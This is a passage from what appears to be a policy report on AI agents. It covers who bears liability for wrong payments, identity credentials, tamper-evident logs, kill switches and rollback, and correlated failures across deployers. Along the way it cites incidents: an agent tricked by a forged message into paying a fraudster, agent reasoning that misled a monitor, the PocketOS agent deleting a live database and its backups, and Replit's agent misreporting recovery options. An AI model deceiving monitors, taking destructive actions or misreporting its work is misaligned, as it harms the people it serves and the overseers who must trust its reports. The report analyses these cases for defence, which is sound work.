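| Payment cap | £3,000 | £5,000 | £8,000 |
| Developer's fix | £400 | £5,000 | £5,400 |
| Both | £3,400 | £2,500 | £5,900 |

The software firm should have the duty to make the fix, because it would spend £400,000 to prevent losses of £5 million across its customers. A court that considered only the £5,000 saved at the water company would wrongly conclude that the fix was too expensive. Once the fix is in place, the cap would cost £3,000 to save another £2,500, so the water company could reasonably leave it out. But if the cap and the fix stopped entirely different wrong payments, using both would eliminate the loss at a total cost of £3,400, and both parties should act.

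The fix pays for itself when there are more than 80 deployers, but it costs less than the cap only when there are at least 134.

Now suppose the fault is local. Years ago, an employee loaded a list of suppliers with outdated bank details, and no other customer uses that list. The software firm would have to spend £400,000 on a fix that saved one company £5,000, while the cap would save the same £5,000 for £3,000. The water company should therefore have the duty, and it is also the only party likely to know that the list is old.

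Each customer would gain by paying an extra £400 for the fix, so in theory customers could get it without a liability rule. But they would need to know that the problem existed and that the fix worked, and most developers publish little about their safety tests. Liability gives the software firm a reason to act even if its customers do not know what to ask for.

### Fault, strict liability, insurance and contracts

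The duty to take precautions does not determine who bears the remaining £5,000. Under a fault rule, victims bear their own losses if everyone has taken reasonable care. That may be acceptable when the victim is the water company, which chose to use an agent and benefits from it, but it is harder to justify when the victim is a household.

Strict liability would compensate the household without making it prove who was careless. It would also reward precautions that a court would not think to require. But if the software firm had to cover every wrong payment, the water company would have little reason to update its supplier list. Yao warns that unpredictable liability could also discourage innovation or send developers to more lenient jurisdictions.

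A sensible rule would make the deployer strictly liable for serious harm to outsiders and let it recover money from the developer according to fault. A household, for example, knows who supplies its water but may never have heard of the AI laboratory behind the agent. The water company has a contract with its software supplier and at least some of the records needed to prove what happened. However, a small deployer might go bankrupt before recovering anything.

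Compulsory insurance could cover that risk, as it does for drivers. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the proposal never became law. An insurer could charge less for an agent with tight permissions and good logs. But it would need reliable failure rates to set a fair price, and nobody has them. Losses might also arrive together. If one faulty update cost each of the software firm's 1,000 customers £50,000, their insurers would face £50 million in claims. Compulsory cover makes most sense for agents that could seriously harm outsiders, perhaps with public support for the largest losses.

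A contract can assign responsibility in more detail than a statute. The water company and the software firm could agree who verifies bank details, how much notice the firm gives before changing the model, and how quickly each side must share its logs. They could settle these terms before a dispute, when neither knows which of them will be at fault.

Critics object that contracts push blame onto the weakest party. Citing an insurance industry report, Goryachev (2026) writes in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. If the water company paid the software firm £20,000 a year and a faulty update cost it £300,000, it could recover at most £20,000, even if the firm was entirely at fault. A large bank might negotiate a higher cap, but a small company would probably have to accept the standard terms.

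The objection is strong, but it applies less to outsiders, because a contract between two companies cannot remove a household's right to sue. The Product Liability Directive also prevents producers from limiting by contract what they owe to injured people. Between businesses, English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but a small company may not be able to afford the case. Legislators could set a minimum level of developer liability for faults that affect many customers and let the parties negotiate the rest. Until they do, the water company could join other utilities in demanding a higher cap on the developer's liability, or limit its agent's spending to an amount the company can afford to lose.

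## What records let an outsider check what an agent did?

Before a court can divide the cost of a wrong payment, someone has to establish which agent sent it and on whose authority. The water company has an interest in the answer, so suppliers, insurers and regulators need records they can check without trusting the company or its agent.

### Identifying the agent and the people behind it

Chan and colleagues divide attribution into identity binding, agent identifiers and certificates. Identity binding links an agent to a legal identity, such as a company's. Even if the company turns out not to be fully responsible, a supplier harmed by the agent at least knows whom to ask. Identity binding also makes it harder for one person to pose as many, as a fraudster did by using fake accounts to stream computer-generated music and take millions of dollars from Spotify. Linking every mouse click to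 a person is probably infeasible, so a binding might cover a group of actions, such as all the steps in one order.

An agent identifier distinguishes one running copy of an agent from another, as a tail number distinguishes aircraft. If one copy of the water company's agent starts sending false orders, a supplier could block that copy and keep trading with the rest. An identifier can also link a copy to any further copies it starts. But anyone could use another agent's identifier, so an agent has to prove that it holds the matching secret key.

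A certificate makes a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has or how it handles confidential information. Anyone relying on the certificate has to verify the claim and check that it belongs to the agent they are dealing with. The issuer also needs a way to withdraw the certificate, because a claim about an agent's behaviour can become outdated.

A certificate is only as reliable as the organization that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checks. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, perhaps because dubious sites had more to gain from being certified. Some claims are also much easier to certify than others. An auditor can confirm that an agent has no payment tool, but nobody can currently guarantee that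 an agent with a payment tool will never pay a fraudster.

### A credential that names both the person and the agent

An identifier is of little use if the agent logs in as someone else. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that agents often impersonate users, for example by operating a web browser as the user. On the website, the agent's actions are then indistinguishable from the user's.

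The usual alternative builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without having their password. At the water company, it could work like this:

1. A finance manager logs in and agrees that the agent may pay invoices.
2. The agent sends the company's authorisation server (the software that issues credentials) the manager's token and proof of its own identity.
3. The server issues a new signed token that names the manager in one field and the agent in another. The token also states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
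4. The agent presents this token to the payment system, which checks the signature and records both names.

*AI Identity* (2026) calls this an "on-behalf-of" token and contrasts it with letting the agent reuse the manager's own token. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a stricter version in which the manager also signs the delegation, which makes it harder to deny later.

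A shared account hides who took an action, because the payment system records the same name for every person and program that uses it. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. It also criticises long-lived API keys, which are passwords for programs, because they work for anyone who finds them.

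The link weakens when agents delegate to other agents. According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), OAuth was not designed to handle this efficiently. A token can list several agents, one inside another, but *AI Identity* found no widely deployed format that lets the recipient verify the whole delegation chain cryptographically. The recipient has to trust that the last server copied the earlier names correctly.

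An agent sometimes acts without anyone logging in, such as when it starts a scheduled job, and the token may identify only the agent. An investigator then has to find the responsible manager from the record of who gave the agent its permissions.

### Identity standards in late 2026

NIST is still deciding what to build. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. They received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By mid-November, NIST had released a summary of the comments but had not yet drafted a project description, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page by NIST's cybersecurity centre,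 NCCoE, that uses "SI" ("super intelligence") in place of "AI". The project will initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a supplier or bank most needs to identify.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, has made more progress on identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft as a starting point. The July version gives every agent exactly one identifier and a credential with an expiry time. It also requires that credentials be kept from the language model, so that a malicious message cannot make the model reveal them. The authors work for companies such as Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, some of which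 sell identity services. This gives them a commercial interest in extending existing standards, but they are also well placed to get the result adopted.

Other proposals have fared worse. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed that the request for a user's consent name the specific agent, but the draft expired in February 2026. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session on forming a working group on auditing agents, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July. In September, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) published a revised design, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, which describes how separate organisations could keep records that fit together. It is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF.

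The water company can therefore give its own agents separate, short-lived credentials today, but it cannot yet assume that a supplier's system will recognise them or that the supplier's agent will have similar ones.

### What a useful log entry holds

Credentials identify who acted, but an outsider also needs a record of what happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that traditional logs typically record that a payment took place without linking it to what the user wanted, who approved it or how authority reached the agent. A more useful entry for one of the water company's payments might look like this:

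| Field | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 02:13:07 | The order of events |
| Agent copy | Invoice agent, copy 7, started by copy 3 | Which copy acted, and what started it |
| Model version | Exact release of the model and of its written instructions | Whether either had recently changed |
| Instruction | Pay the approved invoices in batch 212 | Whether the action fitted the task |
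| Authority | Finance director's policy, payments below £5,000 | Whether the agent was allowed to do it |
| Tool call | Pay £4,800 for invoice 8842 to the account ending 3391 | What the agent actually requested |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment, with its reference number | Whether the bank's record agrees |

Kühlewind and Birkholz would give each log entry a number shared by all entries in the same job and a reference to the event that led to the action. In their example, someone asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the customer ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the customer cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault.

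The design also has each participant record its own part. The payment system should record the request it received, because the agent's report of that request could be wrong. Each change in permission gets a separate entry, so an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any given time. If the payment limit rose from £5,000 to £10,000 on a Tuesday, an £8,000 payment would be a breach on Monday but not on Wednesday.

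### How a hash chain reveals changes

A company that is facing a lawsuit has a reason to edit its log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, and with a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same one. The hash for each entry depends on that entry and on the previous hash:

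*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, the symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value.

Suppose, as a toy example, that a log holds five payments, recorded in hundreds of pounds. For each payment, the hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits of the result. The starting hash is 0. Someone later changes the third payment from £4,800 to £1,800.

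| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Altered payment | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 30 | 14 |
| 3 | 48 | 46 | **18** | **16** |
| 4 | 25 | 47 | 25 | **37** |
| 5 | 40 | 69 | 40 | **99** |

If the forger changes only the payment, it no longer matches the third hash. If the forger corrects the third hash, the fourth no longer matches, and correcting the fourth causes a mismatch in the fifth. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute all three hashes in a fraction of a second, and the altered chain will then look consistent.

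So the company has to give the latest hash, here 69, to someone else before any dispute. An auditor who recomputes the altered chain gets 99 instead of 69 and knows that something has changed. With the toy function, a forger could get back to 69 by also changing the last payment to £1,000. A real hash function such as SHA-256 makes it practically impossible to find a change that restores the original hash.

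The company can still rewrite anything it has logged since it last lodged a hash. At 10,000 actions a day, lodging one every hour would leave up to about 400 entries open to rewriting. The hash could go to the company's bank or its auditor. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest an independently run log that lets operators add records but never change them, and that returns a receipt for each one. Using several such logs would protect against a dishonest operator.

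The chain cannot prove that the log is complete or that its entries are true. If the agent's software never writes an entry for a payment, the next entry follows the previous one and every hash still matches. If the agent records that a supplier confirmed its new bank details by phone when no call took place, the chain preserves the false statement.

An auditor can check an agent's log for missing and false entries by comparing it with someone else's records, such as a bank statement. Payments that appear only on the statement are missing from the log, and payments that appear only in the log are false entries. This works only if the other party keeps honest records. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design cannot help when a service refuses to record what happened or when all the operators collude.

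### Tracing a disputed payment

Consider again the £4,800 that the water company's agent paid to a fraudster after a message with new bank details. An investigator would start at the bank and work back:

1. The bank's record shows the amount, the time, the receiving account and the credential. If several programs share that credential, the trail may end here.
2. The company's authorisation server shows that it issued the credential to copy 7 of the invoice agent. If it recorded only the product's name, the investigator has to compare times, and several copies may have been paying invoices at once.
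3. The log shows that copy 7 paid invoice 8842. Copy 7 may have run for only a few minutes, and if it kept its log on a temporary machine, the log disappeared with it.
4. An earlier entry shows that the agent changed the supplier's bank details after receiving the message. The supplier may have kept no record of whether its own agent sent that message.
5. The shared job number links copy 7 to copy 3, which a scheduler had started. Without that number, the investigator may not be able to tell which task led to the payment.
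6. The permission records lead to the systems administrator who issued the credential and the finance director who approved the payment policy. The policy covers payments below £5,000 but may not mention changes to bank details.

So even a complete trail could lead to a manager who authorised the payment but not the change of bank details that caused the loss. The trail is still useful to a court because it shows that the company let its agent change bank details without anybody deciding that it should.

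If a clerk had clicked "allow" when the bank details changed, the log would record her approval but not whether she had read the request. NIST warns that when people approve requests by reflex, their approvals no longer provide the intended accountability.

### Why the agent did it

Investigators who know what the agent did may run it again to find out why, but it may do something different. When Anthropic reran its research model, for example, the model usually continued the attack it had originally stopped. Models usually choose each word partly at random. The developer may also have replaced the model since the original run, and the agent's memory and the supplier's web page may have changed. Even with randomness turned off, small differences in how the hardware groups and rounds its calculations can change a word, and one different word early in a task can lead to a different action.

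Repeated runs can still provide evidence. Suppose the investigator restores the same model version, instructions and memory, then runs the task 100 times with the supplier's message and 100 times without it. If the agent pays the new account in 90 of the runs with the message and 2 of the runs without it, the message was probably the cause. The investigator can run this test only if the water company saved everything the model received and the laboratory kept the old model.

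Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. They produce this text in the same way as any other output, and it may leave out what influenced the action even if it reads like a candid account. It can also mislead readers, as it misled Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 incident. Investigators should keep the reasoning because it can suggest what to test, but they should give more weight to the tool calls and results.

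### Internal and independent audits

An internal auditor works for the water company but should be someone who did not build or run the agent. She can normally see everything the company holds, including confidential instructions and staff messages, and she can check the agent every week. But she answers to the same board that chose the agent, and she has no automatic right to see the supplier's or the laboratory's records.

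An independent auditor may work for an outside firm or a regulator. Other organisations have more reason to believe the findings, but only if the auditor had enough access. What counts as enough depends on the question:

| Question | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the log? | The full log, and the lodged hashes directly from whoever holds them |
| Is the log complete and true? | Records directly from the bank and suppliers |
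| Did the agent stay within its authority? | The history of its permissions, the company's policies and the delegation records |
| Is it likely to do the same again? | A test copy with the same model version, instructions, memory and tools |
| Did the developer change the model? | The developer's release records |

An auditor who sees only a summary prepared by the company cannot answer these questions. She should also choose which transactions to examine, because a company that picks the sample can leave out the bad ones. If the water company pays for the audit, the auditor may hesitate to report problems for fear of losing a client. A regulator could reduce this pressure by appointing the auditor or inspecting her work.

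Auditors rarely need the model's parameters to investigate a wrong payment. They might need the parameters to look for a hidden fault that tests do not trigger, but current methods cannot reliably read a model's reasons from its internals.

### Privacy, secrecy and storage

The records that make an agent auditable can also expose customers' addresses, employees' private messages and contracts under negotiation. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let a company keep the sensitive text and send only a hash of it to an outside log. If the hash chain also uses that hash in place of the text, the company can later delete a customer's details without breaking the chain. But someone could guess a short text, such as a payment amount, and check whether its hash matches, so the company should add a secret random value to the text before hashing it. The outside log still reveals that something happened and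 when.

Surveillance is a stronger objection, because it applies even if nothing leaks. A number that links an agent's actions across services also links the activities of the person using it. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could threaten people's safety and discourage whistleblowing, and conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. A payment agent should be traceable to a company, but someone who uses an agent to contact a journalist should not have to give a name. In intermediate cases, a service might need to know only that a real person is responsible. Each service can also use a different identifier for the same agent, so that services cannot easily combine their records.

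Even without their content, linked records can show a competitor how large a company's workflow is, which agents take part and how it is organised. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that whenever a request leaves the company, the delegation chain should be replaced with a code that only the company can match to the chain. This hides the workflow from competitors, but an outsider then needs the company's help to trace a payment past that point. A contract could require the company to reveal the chain to an agreed auditor after a dispute, without showing it to every supplier.

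The cost of storage is a weaker objection to keeping logs. If each of the water company's entries took 5 kilobytes, a year of logs would fill about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Saving everything the model read before each action might take 200 kilobytes an entry, or 730 gigabytes a year. Storing that would cost about £15 a month at a monthly rate of 2p per gigabyte. A company this size could therefore afford to keep logs for longer than a legal minimum such as the EU's six months.

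Protecting and reading the logs costs more than storing them. Staff have to control who can open them, respond to requests for personal data and check that the software is still recording what it should. NIST notes that companies often leave passwords and tokens unprotected in logs, where an attacker could find them. The water company should therefore remove credentials from each entry before saving it, and record only which one the agent used.

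## How can an embedded agent be stopped and its effects undone?

The agent may make another wrong payment while a clerk at the water company is still reading the log entry for the first. The company therefore has to halt the agent, often before anybody knows the cause, and then repair what it did.

### Where a halt can take effect

The company can halt its agent at five layers, from the job it is working on to the outside services that accept its requests.

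| Layer | What the halt does | Who controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Tells the agent's software to drop the job | Finance or maintenance staff | Steps already under way, and other jobs |
| Process | Ends the running program | Systems administrator or cloud provider | Other copies, and jobs scheduled elsewhere |
| Credentials | Withdraws the agent's permission to use a system | Systems administrator | Requests that a service has already accepted |
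| Network access | Blocks the agent's traffic | Systems administrator or cloud provider | Work that outside parties are doing for it |
| Receiving service | Refuses the agent's requests | The bank or supplier | The agent's actions at every other service |

*AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, points out that the operator of a control may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Before giving an order, someone has to work out where the harm is coming from, which control would end it with the least disruption, who operates that control and how to check that it worked.

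Cancelling a task is the mildest way to stop an agent, and the least reliable. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source toolkits for building agents. None reliably prevented further actions after a pause, a cancellation or a time limit. In five, an agent could carry out one action while another from the same step was waiting for approval. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear.

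The company therefore needs at least one way to halt the agent from outside the agent's own software, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues. Withdrawing the agent's credentials qualifies, provided the agent cannot issue itself new ones.

An agent can also be too easy to stop. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Someone trying to disrupt the water company could use the same trick, so stop orders should go through a system that verifies the sender. Any finance clerk might be allowed to pause the agent, since a pause is easy to reverse, but only a named manager could delete or restart it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating "suspended" and "retired" as separate states, so that withdrawing an agent's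 authority does not erase the records of what it did.

### Limits that work before anyone notices

Until somebody spots a problem, only limits set in advance can contain it. One such limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. For example, a copy of the agent that looks for a missing delivery note needs only read access to a supplier's ordering system. If the company also uses separate credentials for paying, ordering and changing cloud settings, it can withdraw one and leave the others working.

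A spending limit caps how much money an agent can move, and a rate limit caps how many actions it can take in a given period. An agent's average speed is a poor guide to how fast it can do damage. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database in about nine seconds, which is how long the water company's agent takes for an average action.

Software can also suspend an agent automatically. In a study cited by *The Law of Stop*, a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened. At the water company, that would be about half a minute's warning, which is plenty of time for a program to suspend the agent but barely enough for a person to open the alert.

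### How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but a service may keep accepting a token after the company has withdrawn the agent's permission. Short-lived tokens shorten this period because the agent soon needs a new one, which the server will not issue.

At 10,000 actions a day, the water company's agent takes about seven a minute. The table shows the most actions it could take after withdrawal, and the most money the company could lose if every action were a payment of just under £5,000.

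| Time until the token expires | Further actions | Possible loss | Possible loss with a £50,000 daily limit at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | About 417 | £2.1 million | £50,000 |
| 5 minutes | About 35 | £175,000 | £50,000 |
| 1 minute | About 7 | £35,000 | £35,000 |

For payments, the bank's limit restricts the damage an agent can do more than a 5-minute token does. The token matters more for actions that have no natural cap, such as deleting records or emailing customers.

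A short token life also helps little if the company is slow to notice a fault. Suppose three hours pass before anyone withdraws the permission. The agent takes 1,250 actions in that time, so cutting the token's life from 60 minutes to 5 reduces the total number of actions only from 1,667 to 1,285. Five-minute tokens also have drawbacks. Each copy of the agent must renew its token 288 times a day, and if the authorisation server breaks down, every copy stops within five minutes.

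A valid token does not guarantee that the approval behind an action still stands. An agent may read a manager's approval at nine o'clock and send the payment at eleven, after she has changed her mind. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested five models in such situations. With timely notice of the change, models from OpenAI and Anthropic avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, and the other two avoided fewer. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the receiving service check for a current approval when it carries out the action. A bank cannot see the water company's approvals, so the company would probably have to run its own check before each payment request reaches the bank.

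### Work the agent has already handed on

Suppose the agent has scheduled twelve payments for the next morning, asked a supplier's agent to reserve forty pump seals, and started a second copy of itself to book contractors. The company then ends the agent's process and cancels its token. The bank has already accepted the payments and may send them without checking the token again. The supplier's agent runs on the supplier's own credentials, and the second copy may have its own credential.

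*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a system in which withdrawing one credential also voids every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. That would stop the second copy without its cooperation, but it would not recall the twelve payments.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out a procedure that also covers accepted work:

1. The company records a cut-off for the authority it is withdrawing and issues no new credentials under it.
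2. Each service that can act on the agent's requests installs a block against any further action that relies on that authority.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before its block took effect and what it passed on to others.
4. A coordinator matches every handover that one service sent with a handover that another received. If anything is missing, the result is "indeterminate", however much time has passed.

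The procedure does not stop work that someone else has independently authorised. If the maintenance department also uses the second copy for pump repairs under its own authority, the copy can continue those repairs. Cancelling everything downstream would stop them as well.

In three of Zhu and Wang's test runs, the system used only a cancellation or a cut-off, and an action scheduled earlier still went through. In runs where the receiving service had blocks in place, the service rejected the action. These were small tests without real outside providers, and the procedure depends on every service taking part. If a supplier will not report what its agent is doing, the result is indeterminate. For now, the water company's best substitute is probably a current list of everything its agent has handed on, with a contact at each bank and supplier who can cancel those items.

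### What the company can undo

Halting the agent leaves its past actions in place. How far the company can reverse them depends on what they changed:

| Kind of action | Example | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | The agent changes a cloud setting | Restore the old setting from a backup | Any disruption in the meantime |
| Compensable | It orders forty seals instead of four, or pays an invoice twice | Return the goods or obtain a refund | Fees, delay and reliance on the other party |
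| Irreversible | It emails customers' addresses to a stranger | Warn the customers and ask the recipient to delete the message | The stranger has seen the data |

An action can move down this table as time passes. The company can cancel a payment while its bank is holding it, but once the money reaches a fraudster's account, recovery depends on the other bank and on whether any money is left.

Rollback from a backup also discards good work. If the company restores its midnight backup at three in the afternoon, it loses about 6,250 of the agent's actions, nearly all of them correct, along with everything that staff and customers entered that day. Undoing only the faulty action avoids this but takes more care. Suppose the company has 20 pump seals and the agent wrongly changes the number in the stock table to 200. A fitter then takes five, so the table shows 195. Restoring the old value would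 give 20, but only 15 seals are on the shelf. The right correction is to subtract the 180 that the agent added, which requires a log of both the old and new values.

Even then, a planner may have seen the figure of 195 and cancelled an order for more seals. Correcting the table does not reinstate the order, and the company cannot reinstate it quickly if the supplier has since sold its stock. The company also has to find everyone else who used the wrong figure, and many systems record who changed a number but not who read it. Rollback works best within minutes, before other people have acted on the result.

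The backups must be kept where the agent cannot delete them, since the PocketOS agent deleted nearby backups along with the database. Staff should also test a restoration themselves instead of relying on what the agent says is possible, because Replit's agent was wrong about this.

### The ten US practices of October 2026

After the summer's break-ins, three US agencies published a common procedure for such incidents. They were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cyber security agency. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices in five stages. The last column applies them to the water company.

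| Stage | Practices | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond | Narrow permissions, a tested halt and a named person in charge |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate the monitors and secure them | Alerts on unusual payments, tested with fake ones |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down the unwanted activity | Save the running copy's log and memory, and withdraw its credentials |
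| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Close the gap before restarting the agent |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly | Tell the bank, suppliers and customers, then the regulator |

The technical advice is that organisations should assume agents will frequently find and exploit security mistakes, restrict them to approved network addresses where possible, and build ways to cut them off rapidly. Organisations should also look for places where an agent could leave a copy of itself or keep running unmonitored. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance warns against relying only on other AI systems to restrain an agent. The guidance also recommends that executives take part in decisions to pause or restart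 a project, once they know the risks.

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they say the practices may also apply to deployers. They define an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaches the operator's controls, and they count actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed. The £4,800 payment to a fraudster would therefore probably fall outside the definition, because a forged message prompted it, and the company would handle it as an ordinary cyber attack. Staff may not know in the first few minutes which kind of incident they face, so it makes sense to use the same halt for both.

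These practices could have shortened the summer's incidents, but they don't specify who should do what when a laboratory, a software firm and a water company each hold some of the controls. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced a report on a May meeting, lists clarifying those responsibilities as future work.

### When stopping the agent stops the service

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. A public service often can't be halted safely in this way. If the water company's agent is halted and stops ordering parts, a failed pump may stay broken, and the halt itself may leave a household without water. A halt can also interrupt a job partway. If the agent has switched off an old billing server but not yet started the new one, halting it leaves billing down.

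Managers who expect this kind of damage will hesitate to use the control. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, advises organisations to decide before an incident what they can isolate without breaking live systems, and what doing nothing would cost. Suppose an alarm at the water company has a one in 26 chance of being real, and a real fault would cost £50,000, so ignoring the alarm costs about £1,900 on average. If suspending payments for an hour costs £200 in delays, the duty manager should suspend them. If the only available control stops the whole agent and costs £5,000, she should probably wait for more evidence, even though the danger is the same. Separate credentials for each function make a halt less disruptive, so managers can use it on weaker evidence.

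For a longer halt, the company needs a fallback, which can handle far fewer actions than the agent does. Perhaps only 300 of the 10,000 daily actions cannot wait a day, such as ordering a seal for a failed pump. At five minutes each, staff would need 25 hours to do them, or just over three full shifts. They would also need their own logins, supplier contacts and recent practice. A fixed script could pay invoices that staff had already approved. A second agent built on the same laboratory's model would be a poor fallback, because one faulty update could disable both.

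The water company also needs a fallback for halts it does not choose. Some US proposals would let officials order an AI shutdown, and McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that such a switch could disrupt daily operations around the world. A laboratory might also withdraw a faulty model overnight, for the same reason the company would want to suspend its own agent, and the company would still need parts for its pumps the next morning.

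## What must governments and companies do together?

If an AI laboratory withdraws a faulty model overnight, the water company will be competing with other customers for temporary staff and pump parts the next morning. Its fallback plan may fail because hundreds of other organisations have the same plan, and better controls on its own agent would not solve this problem.

### When every agent obeys its rules

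Agents can jointly cause harm even when each one stays within its limits. A worked example comes from banking, where de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated 200 simple agents that decide on loans. Two groups of applicants were equally creditworthy, but one group had short credit records, so the agents' estimates for its members were less certain. Each agent calculated a cautious score:

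*cautious score* = *estimated creditworthiness* − *λ* × *uncertainty*

Here *λ* is the agent's level of caution, and the agent approves anyone whose score reaches a threshold. The uncertainty was 0.65 for people with short records and 0.30 for everyone else. Suppose one applicant from each group has an estimated creditworthiness of 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. When *λ* is 0.3, their scores are about 0.71 and 0.81, so both get a loan. When *λ* is 1, their scores are 0.25 and 0.60, and only the applicant with the longer record gets one.

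Each agent had to treat applicants with the same cautious score alike, and every agent passed this check throughout. But all the agents adjusted their caution in response to the same loan-loss figures and grew steadily more cautious. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points, the limit the researchers had chosen, to 41. In another version, software monitored the overall gap and restricted some agents whenever it exceeded the limit, which held the gap at 5.2 points.

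The researchers, who work at the Spanish bank Santander, acknowledge that their agents were formulas rather than language models and that the monitoring software had perfect information about the gap. The example also proves less about groups of agents than it seems to, because a single agent with the same formula could produce the same gap if the check didn't cover approval rates, as it didn't here. A bank could find this problem by adding up its own decisions.

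Often nobody can work out the combined effect of all the agents in a market. Suppose 30 water companies each let their agents order up to 40 spare pump seals, and a manufacturer warns of delays. If every agent orders its limit, the supplier will get orders for 1,200 seals when it has only 500. Every agent has obeyed its rule, but a company with a failed pump may find none left. The supplier can see the surge but not which orders are urgent, and each company sees only its own order.

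*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), sorts deployments by the rules that bind all the agents involved. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent, as the water company does with its own copies. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept common rules, such as those of a purchasing marketplace that could ration scarce seals. In "open environments", agents deal with unfamiliar parties under no central authority. A company can move between these situations without deciding to. If a supplier's sales clerk starts using an agent to answer emails, the water company's agent is then dealing with an agent the company does not control.

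The report identifies who could act on each risk but makes no policy recommendations. Few of the companies consulted for the report in mid-2026 had deliberately connected their agents to one another, so most of these collective failures are still predictions.

### One supplier, many failures

Copies of the same agent share its faults. Reid and colleagues contrast this with independently minded employees, who would rarely all make the same mistake on the same day. Agents that share a model may also miss the same errors, so they may be poor at checking each other's work. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which agents worked in sequence as planner, executor and critic, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

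Sharing a supplier can make companies fail at the same time without increasing the average number of failures. Suppose each of the software firm's 1,000 customers has a 1% chance a year of a serious agent failure. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail in a typical year, usually at different times, and each can borrow staff or parts from its neighbours. If every failure comes from a faulty update to a shared model, the long-run average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 companies fail together about once a century. Each customer faces the same 1% risk either way, so it has little reason to pay more for a less popular supplier.

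Conventional software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Each customer had reasonably chosen a well-regarded product.

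CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages and to give customers more control over them. AI laboratories could do the same with new models. But staged releases work best when the first users notice the fault, as they would with a crashed computer. A purchasing agent that has become slightly easier to deceive may look normal for weeks.

### What companies will build unprompted

Governments would not have to build every system that makes agents safer. Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts what companies will provide from what their customers want:

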